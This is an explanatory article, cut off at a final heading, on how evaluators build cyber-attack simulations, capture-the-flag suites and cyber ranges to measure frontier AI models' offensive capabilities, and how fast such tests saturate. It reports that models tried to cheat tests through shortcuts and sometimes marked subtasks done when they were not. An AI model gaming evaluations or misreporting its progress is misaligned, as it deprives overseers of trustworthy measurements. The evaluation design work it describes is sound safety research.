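# Building realistic cyber-attack simulations to test frontier AI models

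## What a simulated attack campaign is, and why shorter tests no longer suffice

A simulated attack campaign tests whether an AI model can carry out a whole cyber attack on an organisation. The model starts with a little access, works through a network of computers built for the test, and tries to reach something of value. AI companies, specialist firms and government institutes run these tests to learn how much a new model could help a criminal or a hostile state. For years, testers relied on much shorter exercises. In August 2026, Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models* quoted several unnamed industry executives as saying that companies once built "first-grade-level tests" for models but now need "university-level simulations".

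Industry executives have loosely compared these tests to school levels, from first grade to university, without defining a scale. A first-grade test roughly means one problem with one answer, such as finding the weakness in a given program. A university-level simulation puts the model inside a network, gives it an objective and lets it decide how to proceed. The model has to produce an attack campaign, a linked series of actions that leads from a starting position to a final objective. The executives say test runs sometimes last up to 72 hours.

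A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot attack anything. Evaluators turn it into an agent, a model that acts over many steps by using tools and reading the results. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for testing AI, describe the process in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 model. Software around the model, called the scaffold (or harness), sends it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The scaffold turns the model's reply into a command, runs it on a closed-off virtual computer and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its allowance. The allowance may be a number of messages (100 in the American half of the o1 tests) or a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in word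 fragments called tokens. A score therefore depends on the scaffold and the allowance as well as the model.

### Four kinds of test

Pellworth Freight is an invented haulage company with 200 employees, an office network and a database of customer records that an attacker would like to copy. Evaluators could build four quite different tests around it.

The simplest test is a set of graded questions. The model gets a written description of Pellworth's mail server and has to explain which setting is unsafe. An answer counts as correct if it matches a key or if a human or automated grader accepts it. Ghanem (2025) recalls in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that many evaluations looked like this in 2023, when his institute was designing its first cyber tests. But a model can describe an attack well and still fail at every practical step. In *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, the security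 firm Irregular distinguishes knowledge from practical skill and sets out to measure practical skill.

UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) was early to adopt capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, which are self-contained security puzzles of the kind that students and professionals solve in competitions. Evaluators hide a random string, the flag, on one vulnerable Pellworth server and give the agent access to the server. The agent succeeds if it submits the string. A program can check that instantly, so evaluators can collect dozens of CTFs into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and run it on each new model. Ghanem explained that automatic grading was a large part of the appeal for the institute, which often had only a short window of access before a model's release.

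In May 2024, AISI (2024) published early results from tests of five publicly available models. Each model had three attempts at each of 83 problems from a competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school problems. On the university problems, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file (work out what a finished program does) but made no progress on any other type of problem. Solutions to public puzzles circulate online and may end up in training data, so the institute also had experts write ten private ones. The models did about as well on those, which suggests that memorised answers do not explain the scores. University-level tests in the literal sense therefore already existed in 2024, so the executives must have meant something much harder than a university puzzle.

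CTFs mostly leave out the setting of an attack. According to Ghanem, a typical CTF runs only on Linux and has at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another. It has few false trails and almost never any realistic monitoring. It also requires little reconnaissance, partly because competition players would find it tedious, although he thought this work could reveal a lot about models. At Pellworth, a solved CTF shows that the agent can break into one server once somebody has pointed it there, but not whether it would have picked that server out of the whole network or whether anyone would have noticed the attempt.

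A cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or measuring attacks, supplies much of that setting. The agent now starts with one Pellworth employee's account and the instruction to obtain the customer records. The designers have included a planted path, a route to the records on which each discovery opens the way to the next machine. Reaching the records counts as full success, and milestones, defined points along the way, earn partial credit. The agent may have to back out of a dead end, or apply something it learnt in one part of the network to a very different part. Ghanem said that UK AISI's ranges assume the attacker already has a foothold, because there are many ways to get one and the team cares more about what happens next. Because the agent has working tools, the test also needs containment, meaning measures that keep it from affecting outside systems.

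The planted path is the range's main limitation as evidence, because it guarantees that a solution exists and that the solution consists of weaknesses the designers already understood. Most ranges have also lacked active defence, meaning people or software that watch the network and respond during an attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which covers an Anthropic model, reports that the institute's ranges had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

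The last option is a target with no known solution. Evaluators can harden Pellworth's network with recommended security controls, without planting an attack path. Or they can replace the simulated company with a current version of a real product that such a company would use. Any route the evaluators can verify counts as success, and a success is strong evidence of the agent's ability, since nobody planted the route. A failure is much harder to interpret, because a hardened network may contain no route to find, whereas an agent that fails on a planted path has missed one that exists.

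One comparison suggests that tests with planted flaws can overstate a model's ability to find real ones. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the consultancy Booz Allen tested nine frontier models, and all nine scored near the maximum on a deliberately planted flaw but zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large production library. A single flaw in a single library is thin evidence about real-world bug-finding, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* said in May 2026 that defenders were reporting significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat planted and unplanted flaws as interchangeable.

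### What "expert level" means

UK AISI's rating of its narrow tasks, the CTFs, is the closest thing this field has to a school-grade scale. Reviewers rate each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. US AISI and UK AISI defined the levels as follows.

| Level | Who could be expected to solve the task |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with some technical skill, such as a software engineer, but little or no knowledge of security |
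| Apprentice | A security professional with 1 to 3 years' experience |
| Practitioner | A security professional with 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of several areas of security |

The scale had two more levels above these, for moderately and well-resourced nation states, but neither had any tasks. The institutes thought it inherently difficult to write automated tests for actors that sophisticated and well funded. The expert level had only two tasks at the end of 2024. By 2026 the suite had grown to 95 CTFs across the four levels, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* names two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, as partners on the advanced ones.

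In late 2024, the leading models could solve most, but not all, of the tasks at the technical non-expert level, the lowest on this scale. Given ten attempts at each task, o1 solved 79% of them at least once. For apprentice tasks, the joint report gives 36% in its detailed results and 46% in its summary. At apprentice level or above, o1 completed none of the tasks that required planning and executing an attack over several steps, though UK AISI had too few such tasks to draw a firm conclusion. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025.

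The labels are rough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, defines "apprentice" as less than one year of experience, down from one to three in the earlier definition, and "expert" as more than ten. Tasks that are harder for people are also not always harder for models. In the 2024 tests, o1 failed one non-expert task in all ten attempts but solved a fair share of the apprentice tasks. AISI's other measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI says the same problem applies there, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

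Harder puzzles can delay saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly all of a test and it no longer distinguishes between them, but they may not delay it for long. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. Even an expert-level CTF, which requires deeper knowledge than an apprentice-level one, still gives the agent a single self-contained problem. AISI describes these tasks as testing specific skills "in isolation", whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

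### Why separate skills do not add up to a campaign

A model that has passed a CTF for every skill the Pellworth attack requires might still fail to carry out the attack, because none of those CTFs tested its ability to decide what to do next. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* separates narrow technical skills, which have a well-defined goal and clear criteria for success, from broad agentic tasks, which tend to be open-ended. Irregular leaves planning and orchestration out of its list of cyber skills because they are not specific to security, and notes that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. The omission is reasonable in a taxonomy, but anyone who predicts attacks from a list of passed skills will overlook this common cause of failure. Irregular takes account of this in *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which reports performance on single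 steps separately from the number of multi-step scenarios the model completed.

The chance of failure also grows as a campaign gets longer. A UK AISI range called The Last Ones has 32 steps. If the steps are independent and any failure ends the attempt, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 19% chance of reaching the objective (0.95^32). At 99% per step the chance is 72%, and at 90% it is 3%. To finish half its attempts, an agent needs almost 98% on every step. A benchmark of separate tasks would show little difference between 95% and 99%, even though an agent at 95% would usually fail the 32-step campaign and one at 99% would usually complete it.

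Agents do not stop at their first mistake. When a command fails, the error message goes into the record and the agent tries something else. Suppose an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step notices half of its failures and retries those steps once, with the same chance of success. Its reliability per step rises only to about 97.4%, but its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 43%. If it notices every failure, that chance is 92%. The outcome depends heavily on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. A short puzzle reveals little about this ability because mistakes in it tend to show up at once.

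Early models were poor at finding and fixing their own mistakes. In the long software tasks that AISI ran in 2024, agents made good initial plans but then did not test their work enough or failed to correct an early mistake. Sometimes they recorded a subtask as done when it was not. This last kind of error does more damage than the simple model accounts for, because the agent builds on it for hours without retrying the subtask.

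The formula can also overestimate an agent's chance of success. Steps differ in difficulty, and one that the agent cannot do at all will block every attempt, however high its average success rate across steps. If defenders are active, a failed try may alert them and make the agent lose its foothold. Recovery, which takes little effort in an undefended range, then becomes difficult. Evaluators therefore have to run the whole campaign, because they cannot work out its result from scores on its parts.

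They had begun to do so by 2025, with modest results at first. The AISI report of that December covers the first three of nine flags in one range, which together formed a multi-step attack. Models increasingly captured the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. The institute scored each flag in isolation, so these low rates do not reflect the added difficulty of linking the stages.

### Who builds the tests and who uses them

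Government institutes build some of these tests themselves and borrow others. UK AISI has written its own CTFs and ranges. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran o1 on Cybench, a set of 40 competition puzzles assembled by Stanford researchers. NIST, CAISI's parent standards agency, has published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. AI developers run their own exercises too. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with a US national laboratory, whose researchers used the company's Claude model to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Axios names Wiz and Vals AI among the commercial builders.

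Irregular supplies testing infrastructure to several of the largest AI developers and to the UK government, so no client has to build everything alone. But a single fault can also reach many clients at once, and the executives told Calcalist that this happened in the summer of 2026.

Developers are the first to use the results. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their findings before the public release, while it could still adjust its safeguards (the refusals, classifiers and monitoring meant to prevent misuse). In the United States, testers have depended on developers' consent for this access. Rozen and Godoy reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with CAISI voluntarily. Governments also use the results to set policy and advise defenders. According to Ghanem, these two uses suit different designs: a range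 modelled on the systems a government worries about most helps with regulation and large policy decisions, while fine-grained realism shows what current models do well and badly, and so what defenders should watch for.

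## Judging when a test has become too easy, and how long its replacement will last

A saturated test is little help in decisions about the newest models, so the people who commission a range have to judge whether the current test is saturated and how many months a new one would last. The second judgement is harder, because a range can take months to build and models may become too capable for it before it is finished.

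### Signs of saturation

UK AISI's narrow suite is useful for seeing when a test has become too easy, because it has four levels of difficulty and several years of results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the suite had 96 tasks in July 2026. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models: 18 at the technical non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert.

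The most obvious sign that a test has become too easy is a score near the ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved practitioner tasks 99% of the time in spring 2026, and The Decoder reports that every current frontier model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February. But the average over a whole suite can mislead. A model that solved every task below expert level, the hardest level, and none of the expert tasks would still score 89% on the 70 tasks, which looks close to saturation.

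Leading models also start to get the same score even though they differ in other ways. On expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview in April, so that model's published score has changed by more than the gap between the two models. The expert tasks still separated both from GPT-5.4, which scored 52.4%. But comparisons on small sets of hard tasks are noisy. The 70-task set has eight expert tasks, so five attempts at each make 40 attempts. With that many attempts, two models that each succeed about 70% of the time would differ by 20 points or more about one time in twenty by chance.

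Ranges can stop separating models in the same way. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run. The completion rate doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster, with a median run of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

Success on the hardest tasks gives the earliest warning that a test is becoming too easy, because it can come while the average score is still well below the maximum. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving the suite's six longest tasks, which take a human expert at least eight hours each, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Evaluators should not wait for models to solve every task, because a few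 failures can persist after a test has otherwise become too easy. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

A tight token budget or a weak scaffold can hide all of these signs, so a test may seem to have room left when it doesn't. Until recently, AISI found that extra budget rarely changed results, because many models stalled early and used the extra tokens without getting further. Newer models keep making progress, and agents solved about 8% of the narrow tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. AISI therefore recommends plotting success against budget and treating the score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. AISI also reported in 2025 that, in one experiment, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a model's success rate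 by nearly 10 percentage points on a set of development tasks.

Saturation also depends on which models the evaluators want to compare, because a test that can no longer rank the leading models can still measure how far behind the others are. In 2026, AISI used the 70 tasks to place two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to five months behind the closed models they matched.

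### Inflated scores

A high score may also mean that the solutions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. The remedy is to write new private tasks of the same difficulty, rather than the harder tasks that a saturated test needs. A team that mistakes contamination for saturation might spend months building a 20-hour range, then find that models that had memorised the old puzzles cannot get past its first few steps.

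Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that top scores on Cybench, the public set of competition puzzles, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025. Nobody could tell from Cybench alone how much of that increase was real, because some of the scores cover only part of the set and some older results were corrected downward for contamination.

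The best check for contamination is to run models on private tasks of similar difficulty, as AISI did in its 2024 tests, since contamination should raise only the public score. Irregular has a set for this purpose called Atomic Tasks. Outside experts design each task to test a single foundational skill, such as analysing a cryptographic scheme or taking apart a network protocol. Irregular keeps the designs private and avoids overlap with public challenges. On the hardest of the three tiers, where a model may have to chain several vulnerabilities or work out an undocumented protocol, the success rate stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn.

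The private scores climbed at about the same time as the public ones, which is good evidence that most of the improvement was real. It is weaker evidence of how much the models themselves improved, because each point in Irregular's series averages the most capable models of the moment, run with whatever scaffold the firm was using. Irregular credits part of the jump to better scaffolds and tools. The firm also publishes only aggregate results, so outsiders cannot inspect the tasks.

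Targeted training can make a public test too easy even when its answers haven't leaked. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. By the last quarter of 2025, the firm considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, and an agent trained with benchmarks in mind may improve more on them than on other tasks. Slater's account is better evidence that the public tests had lost their value to developers than that models without extra training could solve them.

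Private tests are still open to shortcuts, in which an agent exploits a fault in the test instead of doing the task. AISI found that every model it checked for this kind of cheating tried it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If AISI caught every case, shortcuts can account for at most about 14 percentage points of a model's success rate over those runs. That is far too little to explain a rise from zero to 73% on expert tasks, but enough to reverse the order of two models a few points apart.

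### How quickly models have improved

On AISI's apprentice-level tasks, the best models succeeded just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time in 2025. AISI averaged ten attempts per task for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five from GPT-5 onwards, but the rise in success is much too large for that difference to matter.

Time horizons are more useful than a percentage of this kind for planning a new range. They are measured in hours of human work, and designers can estimate the length of a planned range in the same unit. A percentage cannot go above 100, and it has no fixed relation to the difficulty of an unbuilt test.

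To calculate a time horizon, AISI first assigns each narrow task the time a human expert would need to complete it. It has timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the task length at which that rate falls to 80%, or to 50% for a less demanding version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI calculates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of successive leading models.

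In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rates. In February 2026 it used models from late 2024 onward to re-estimate the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model still gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends. AISI said in May that it could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

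By then the suite was too easy to settle the matter. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap and a simple scaffold partly so that the suite can still measure progress, because without the cap the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But the resulting horizons are well below what a well-funded attacker could get from the same models.

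In AISI's July analysis, the leading models' 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The suite's longest task in May was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure seems to rest on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the doubling time over that period was 4.7 months with the small budget, it would be about 2.9 months with the large one. AISI had posted no newer horizon estimate by 25 November 2026, although OpenAI had released stronger models since July.

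Other researchers have found similar doubling times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which tested ten professional security experts for comparison. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, and a 50% horizon of about three hours for the best models with two million tokens. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of roughly five months across five benchmarks. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using results from METR, the research non-profit whose method these studies adapt.

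Studies agree much less on the horizon itself than on its doubling time. Peters put the 50% horizon of the best models at 6 minutes in June 2025, while AISI's figure for mid-2025, at the same success rate, was over an hour. A tenfold gap equals more than three doublings, or about 16 months of progress at AISI's February rate. Anyone planning a range can use a doubling time from another study with some confidence, but should measure the current horizon on tasks and budgets like their own.

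### The expected life of a new range

Suppose the horizon is now H hours and doubles every D months. After t months it will be H × 2^(t/D) hours. Setting this equal to the length of the new range and solving for t gives a simple planning formula:

expected life = doubling time × log2(task length / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon must double to reach the length of the range. Suppose a range would take a human expert 20 hours, the current horizon is 5 hours, and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. Going from 5 hours to 20 takes two doublings, so the range is expected to last 9.4 months from the day of the estimate. If the team needs five months to build the range, they can use it for only 4.4 months.

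The range's "life" ends when the best model's success rate on it reaches the rate used for the horizon, either 50% or 80%. With an 80% horizon, the first completions should come before the range expires. The five-hour figure is only an illustration, but it lies between AISI's two estimates for July 2026, and the result changes a great deal between those estimates.

| Current horizon | Doubling time | Expected life of a 20-hour range | Left after a five-month build |
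|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 5 hours | 8 months | 16 months | 11 months |
| 2 hours | 4.7 months | 15.6 months | 10.6 months |
| 14 hours | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | None: it expires 2.6 months before it opens |

A team that still trusted the eight-month estimate would expect 11 months of use, while the February estimate gives 4.4 months. The token budget matters even more. The project looks sensible with the 2-hour horizon but is pointless with the 14-hour horizon, though both describe the leading models of the same month. Tests on ranges usually allow large token budgets (AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt), so the 14-hour figure is more relevant.

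### How far to trust the formula

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, allows a rough check, because AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Getting from there to 20 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or 29 months at 4.7 months each, so the range should have lasted until early 2028. But Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 by May.

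The success rate was six out of ten rather than 80%, and Sonnet 4.5 was not quite the best cyber model of its day, but these differences are too small to explain a gap of nearly two years. The token budget explains much more of it. The 16-minute figure came from attempts with 2.5 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. AISI's 14-hour horizon for 50 million tokens fits far better, since a 20-hour range is somewhat longer than that horizon and the best model's success rate was somewhat below 80%. This agreement doesn't justify much confidence, because it involves only one range and the horizon was estimated after the event.

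Even with the right budget, the formula works only if the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult models find it. The evidence for this is decent on average. Across 78 of AISI's narrow tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, though individual tasks varied a lot around that trend. The estimate of human time for a new range is also likely to be a guess, because few people will have completed it. If the 20-hour range in the example really takes 10 hours, its useful life shortens by one doubling time, or 4.7 months, which is more than the 4.4 months it was expected to last.

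The formula also assumes that the horizon keeps growing at the same rate. AISI calls its exponential an imperfect model, not a prediction. The rate had already changed once, from eight months to 4.7, before two models exceeded it in the spring of 2026. Growth also comes in jumps, when a developer releases a model or improves an existing one, so a range can seem hard enough for months and then become too easy within a week. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, whereas neither of the newer Astra models failed in a completed run. When results are all or nothing like this, the range's owners see no gradual rise in scores during which they could prepare a replacement.

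The weakest assumption may be that a range resembles the tasks used to calculate the horizon. AISI calculates its horizons from self-contained puzzles and left out its ranges because it had only two. A model can be better at one kind of test than the other. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. That put it four months behind the leaders on the puzzles and almost seven on the range. Long chains of steps may therefore keep a range useful for longer. Active defence may extend that time further, but horizons based on undefended puzzles can't be used to estimate by how much.

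For an undefended range, most of the known sources of error, including small budgets and out-of-date trends, make the expected life too long. A sensible planner would treat the estimate as closer to the best case than to the middle of the possible outcomes, and recalculate it after every major model release.

### Harder, earlier or extendable

One response is to build a much harder range, but simply making it longer is a poor way to do this. Each doubling of a range's length adds only one doubling time to its life, so adding a year requires a range nearly six times as long, with about 117 hours of expert work instead of 20. Longer ranges presumably take longer to build too. If build time grows in proportion to length, a 40-hour range has an expected life of 14.1 months but takes ten months to build. That leaves 4.1 months of use, slightly less than the 20-hour range gives. On these numbers,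 no length gives more than about 4.7 months of use.

Difficulty has to come from elsewhere. AISI reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, when it warned that environments without defences would no longer be hard enough to separate the most capable models, and it planned hardened ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Irregular has moved towards real software in its FrontierCyber test, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the test still separates that model from GPT-5.6 Sol. A replacement can also be too hard. If every model scores zero, the test cannot rank them, and Irregular's hard tier was in roughly that position until mid-2025. Partial credit for milestones reduces this risk.

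Another response is to start building the next range before models have solved the last one. In the worked example, the 20-hour range opens in month 5 and expires in month 9.4. If its replacement also takes five months to build, work must start by month 4.4, before the first range opens. The horizon will have grown to about 9.6 hours by then, so the replacement must be about 38 hours long to have the same expected life. Keeping an unbroken series at this pace means running and paying for two projects at once. AISI seems to have accepted something like this. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the institute as saying it has built "a series of harder ranges" since April 2026.

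It is hard to build a range nearly twice as long from scratch in the same five months, which is the main argument for ranges that designers can extend. The network, scoring and containment stay in place while the team adds machines, defences or a different starting point. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Stormbreaker, a US Department of Energy tool, takes the idea further by making a scenario progressively harder until the model fails, then reporting the level at which it failed. But scores from different versions of a range are not comparable. To know how much of a change in the results comes from the models, evaluators have to rerun some older models on each new version or keep the old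 version unchanged alongside it.

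## Writing the scenario and its chain of steps

The designers of a range write a scenario before anyone sets up a machine. It defines who is attacking, what they want, where they start, and what lies between that starting point and their goal. It also limits what evaluators can conclude. For example, if the attacker starts inside the network, the results can't show whether the model could have broken in.

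### From the attacker to the objective

Designers start with the harm they want to measure, because the choice of attacker and target depends on it. For Pellworth Freight, the invented haulage company, the harm could be the theft of its customer records by a criminal group of moderate skill. A government worried about power cuts needs a different attacker, with industrial equipment as the target. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026), which describes a testbed for such attacks, requires the industrial network to be the attacker's main objective and not a minor part of a wider attack on the company.

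Scenarios are often based on real incidents. MITRE, an American research organisation, publishes a ten-step scenario modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, this scenario combines methods from several of the group's campaigns instead of re-enacting one. For its own suite of scenarios, according to *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular breaks a real incident down into the attacker's decisions and the conditions that shaped them, then builds a new environment with the same structure. This protects the test against memorised answers, but Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders can't check how closely they follow the incidents.

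The attacker's skill matters too. CyScenarioBench concentrates on low-skilled attackers, who would rely on a model to plan the attack as well as to speed it up. Irregular wants to distinguish models that only help capable attackers work faster from models that enable attacks by people who otherwise couldn't carry them out. A range in which the agent works alone measures neither effect directly, because there is no human attacker for the agent to help.

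The scenario then has to specify exactly what the agent starts with. Like AISI's ranges, both scenarios in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) begin after a first breach. They also contain traces of the earlier intrusion, as military exercises often do.

An agent may not start from the position the scenario specifies. In Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, the agents were meant to take over some outward-facing machines before they could reach the protected internal systems. Help Net Security reports that a routing error let them skip that step. Leftovers from an earlier attempt can also give an agent a head start. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by using another model's progress. Designers should therefore check that everything the scenario puts out of reach is actually unreachable, and restore the range before every attempt.

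The objective needs an equally precise definition. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* counts the machines over which the agent gains full control. This gives credit for any route, but a receptionist's laptop counts as much as the server with the customer records. Pellworth's designers could instead add a unique, made-up customer record to the database. A program can then confirm that the agent reached the records by checking whether it returned that customer's details.

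### Stages and milestones

The chain is easiest to plan backwards from the objective. To copy Pellworth's records, the agent needs access to the database server. Only one part of the network can reach that server, so the agent first needs access to a machine in that part, and so on back to the starting position. A simple version has four stages. The expert times here are invented.

| Stage | Purpose | Milestone at the end | Expert time |
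|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is there | Learn the layout and pick out the systems worth pursuing | Agent names the server that holds the records | 2 hours |
| Gaining access | Get beyond the first machine | Agent controls a second machine | 3 hours |
| Moving between systems | Get to the part of the network that can reach the records | Agent controls a machine there | 6 hours |
| Reaching the objective | Copy the records | Agent returns the made-up customer | 1 hour |

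An agent that stops after the second stage has passed half of the milestones but done only 5 of the 12 hours of work. An agent that stops near the end of the third stage has done almost 11 hours but gets the same score. The designers should therefore split the long third stage into several milestones, so that each one represents a similar amount of expert time.

The milestones in the table describe what the agent has achieved, but not how. If the second milestone required the agent to use a particular planted weakness, an agent that got onto the machine another way would get no credit for that progress.

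Evaluators also have to decide whether to tell the agent when it passes a milestone. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in AISI's range runs, models learnt whether they had finished but got no signal of partial progress. Evaluators have good reason to use such signals sparingly, because they would probably help an agent in a range by confirming which trail to follow, and few real attackers get that confirmation. In the same study, repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, added 25 percentage points when models learnt whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not.

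### Estimating the human time

Knowing how long a human expert would take to complete the whole route lets evaluators compare a range with other tests and estimate how long the range will stay useful. They can time experts who attempt the range or ask experts to estimate the time. AISI does both for its narrow tasks, though it has only a few timings for the six longest ones. It publishes estimates for its ranges.

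Timing seems the more reliable method, but experts differ in speed and some give up. If three people attempt the Pellworth range and the slowest quits after 20 hours, the average time for the other two will be too low. Timing the designers instead wouldn't work, because they already know the route.

Estimates can also be too low, because an expert who reads the written solution may add up the time each step takes and leave out the hours a newcomer would spend on approaches that don't work. Asking for an estimate for each stage helps, since evaluators can then check the total against a few timed attempts at single stages.

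### More than a row of puzzles

Four CTFs in a row would cover the same technical skills as Pellworth's four stages. According to Irregular, a scenario also tests orchestration, the ability to combine techniques, information and decisions into a single plan and keep changing it as the situation develops.

CyScenarioBench builds its scenarios from attack trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways to reach an objective. Each point in a tree lists what the attacker needs before taking that step. Suppose the agent finds login details on a Pellworth office machine. In a CTF they would almost certainly be the answer, or the key to it, but in a scenario the agent has to work out which systems accept them and whether any of those systems leads towards the records. It may have to choose between two routes, one of which is a dead end. It also has to respect constraints, such as an order not to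 touch the lorry-scheduling system. If the login details are out of date, it has to notice that its picture of the network is wrong and correct it.

Irregular makes the environment less predictable by adding simulated employees, some more cautious than others, and recorded meetings that contain useful information. This adds realism, but probably also makes it harder to tell whether a difference between two attempts came from the agent or the employees.

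The benchmark has three nested levels. A task-level test covers one skill, a path-level test covers one branch of the attack tree, and a campaign-level test covers the full attack with several possible routes. These levels help evaluators find out why an agent failed. If it passes every task but fails the branch that contains them, it probably has the technical skills but has trouble combining them. Irregular also records how attempts fail, such as by choosing the wrong branch or following an unproductive plan. It acknowledges that it can only coarsely measure how errors build up over time, and that the benchmark doesn't yet fully cover several agents working together.

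Irregular also argues that tests of separate tasks hide failures of integration and "therefore underestimate operational risk". But hiding these failures seems to make evaluators overestimate the risk, because a model that passes the tasks but can't combine them is less dangerous than its task scores suggest.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In April 2025 Hack The Box, a security training company, held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and matched the human teams on one-step problems, but the human teams did far better on the final multi-step ones. This account comes from a company launching its own AI range, and the models it describes are now old.

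MITRE began work on its own framework for such tests, OCCULT (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing), in the spring of 2024. The framework links its scenarios to catalogues of techniques that real attackers have used, so evaluators can say which parts of known attacker behaviour a test covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* describes its simulation platform, CyberLayer, which gives an agent the same kind of output as a real network would. The team records the agent's commands, choice of tools, stated reasoning and the resulting network activity. They want to know whether the agent finishes, how well it performs, how it adapts and how visible it would be to a defender.

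A simulated network of this sort is easy to repeat exactly, but an agent can presumably find only what the simulator's developers included. A range built from real operating systems may contain weaknesses that nobody planned.

### The Last Ones

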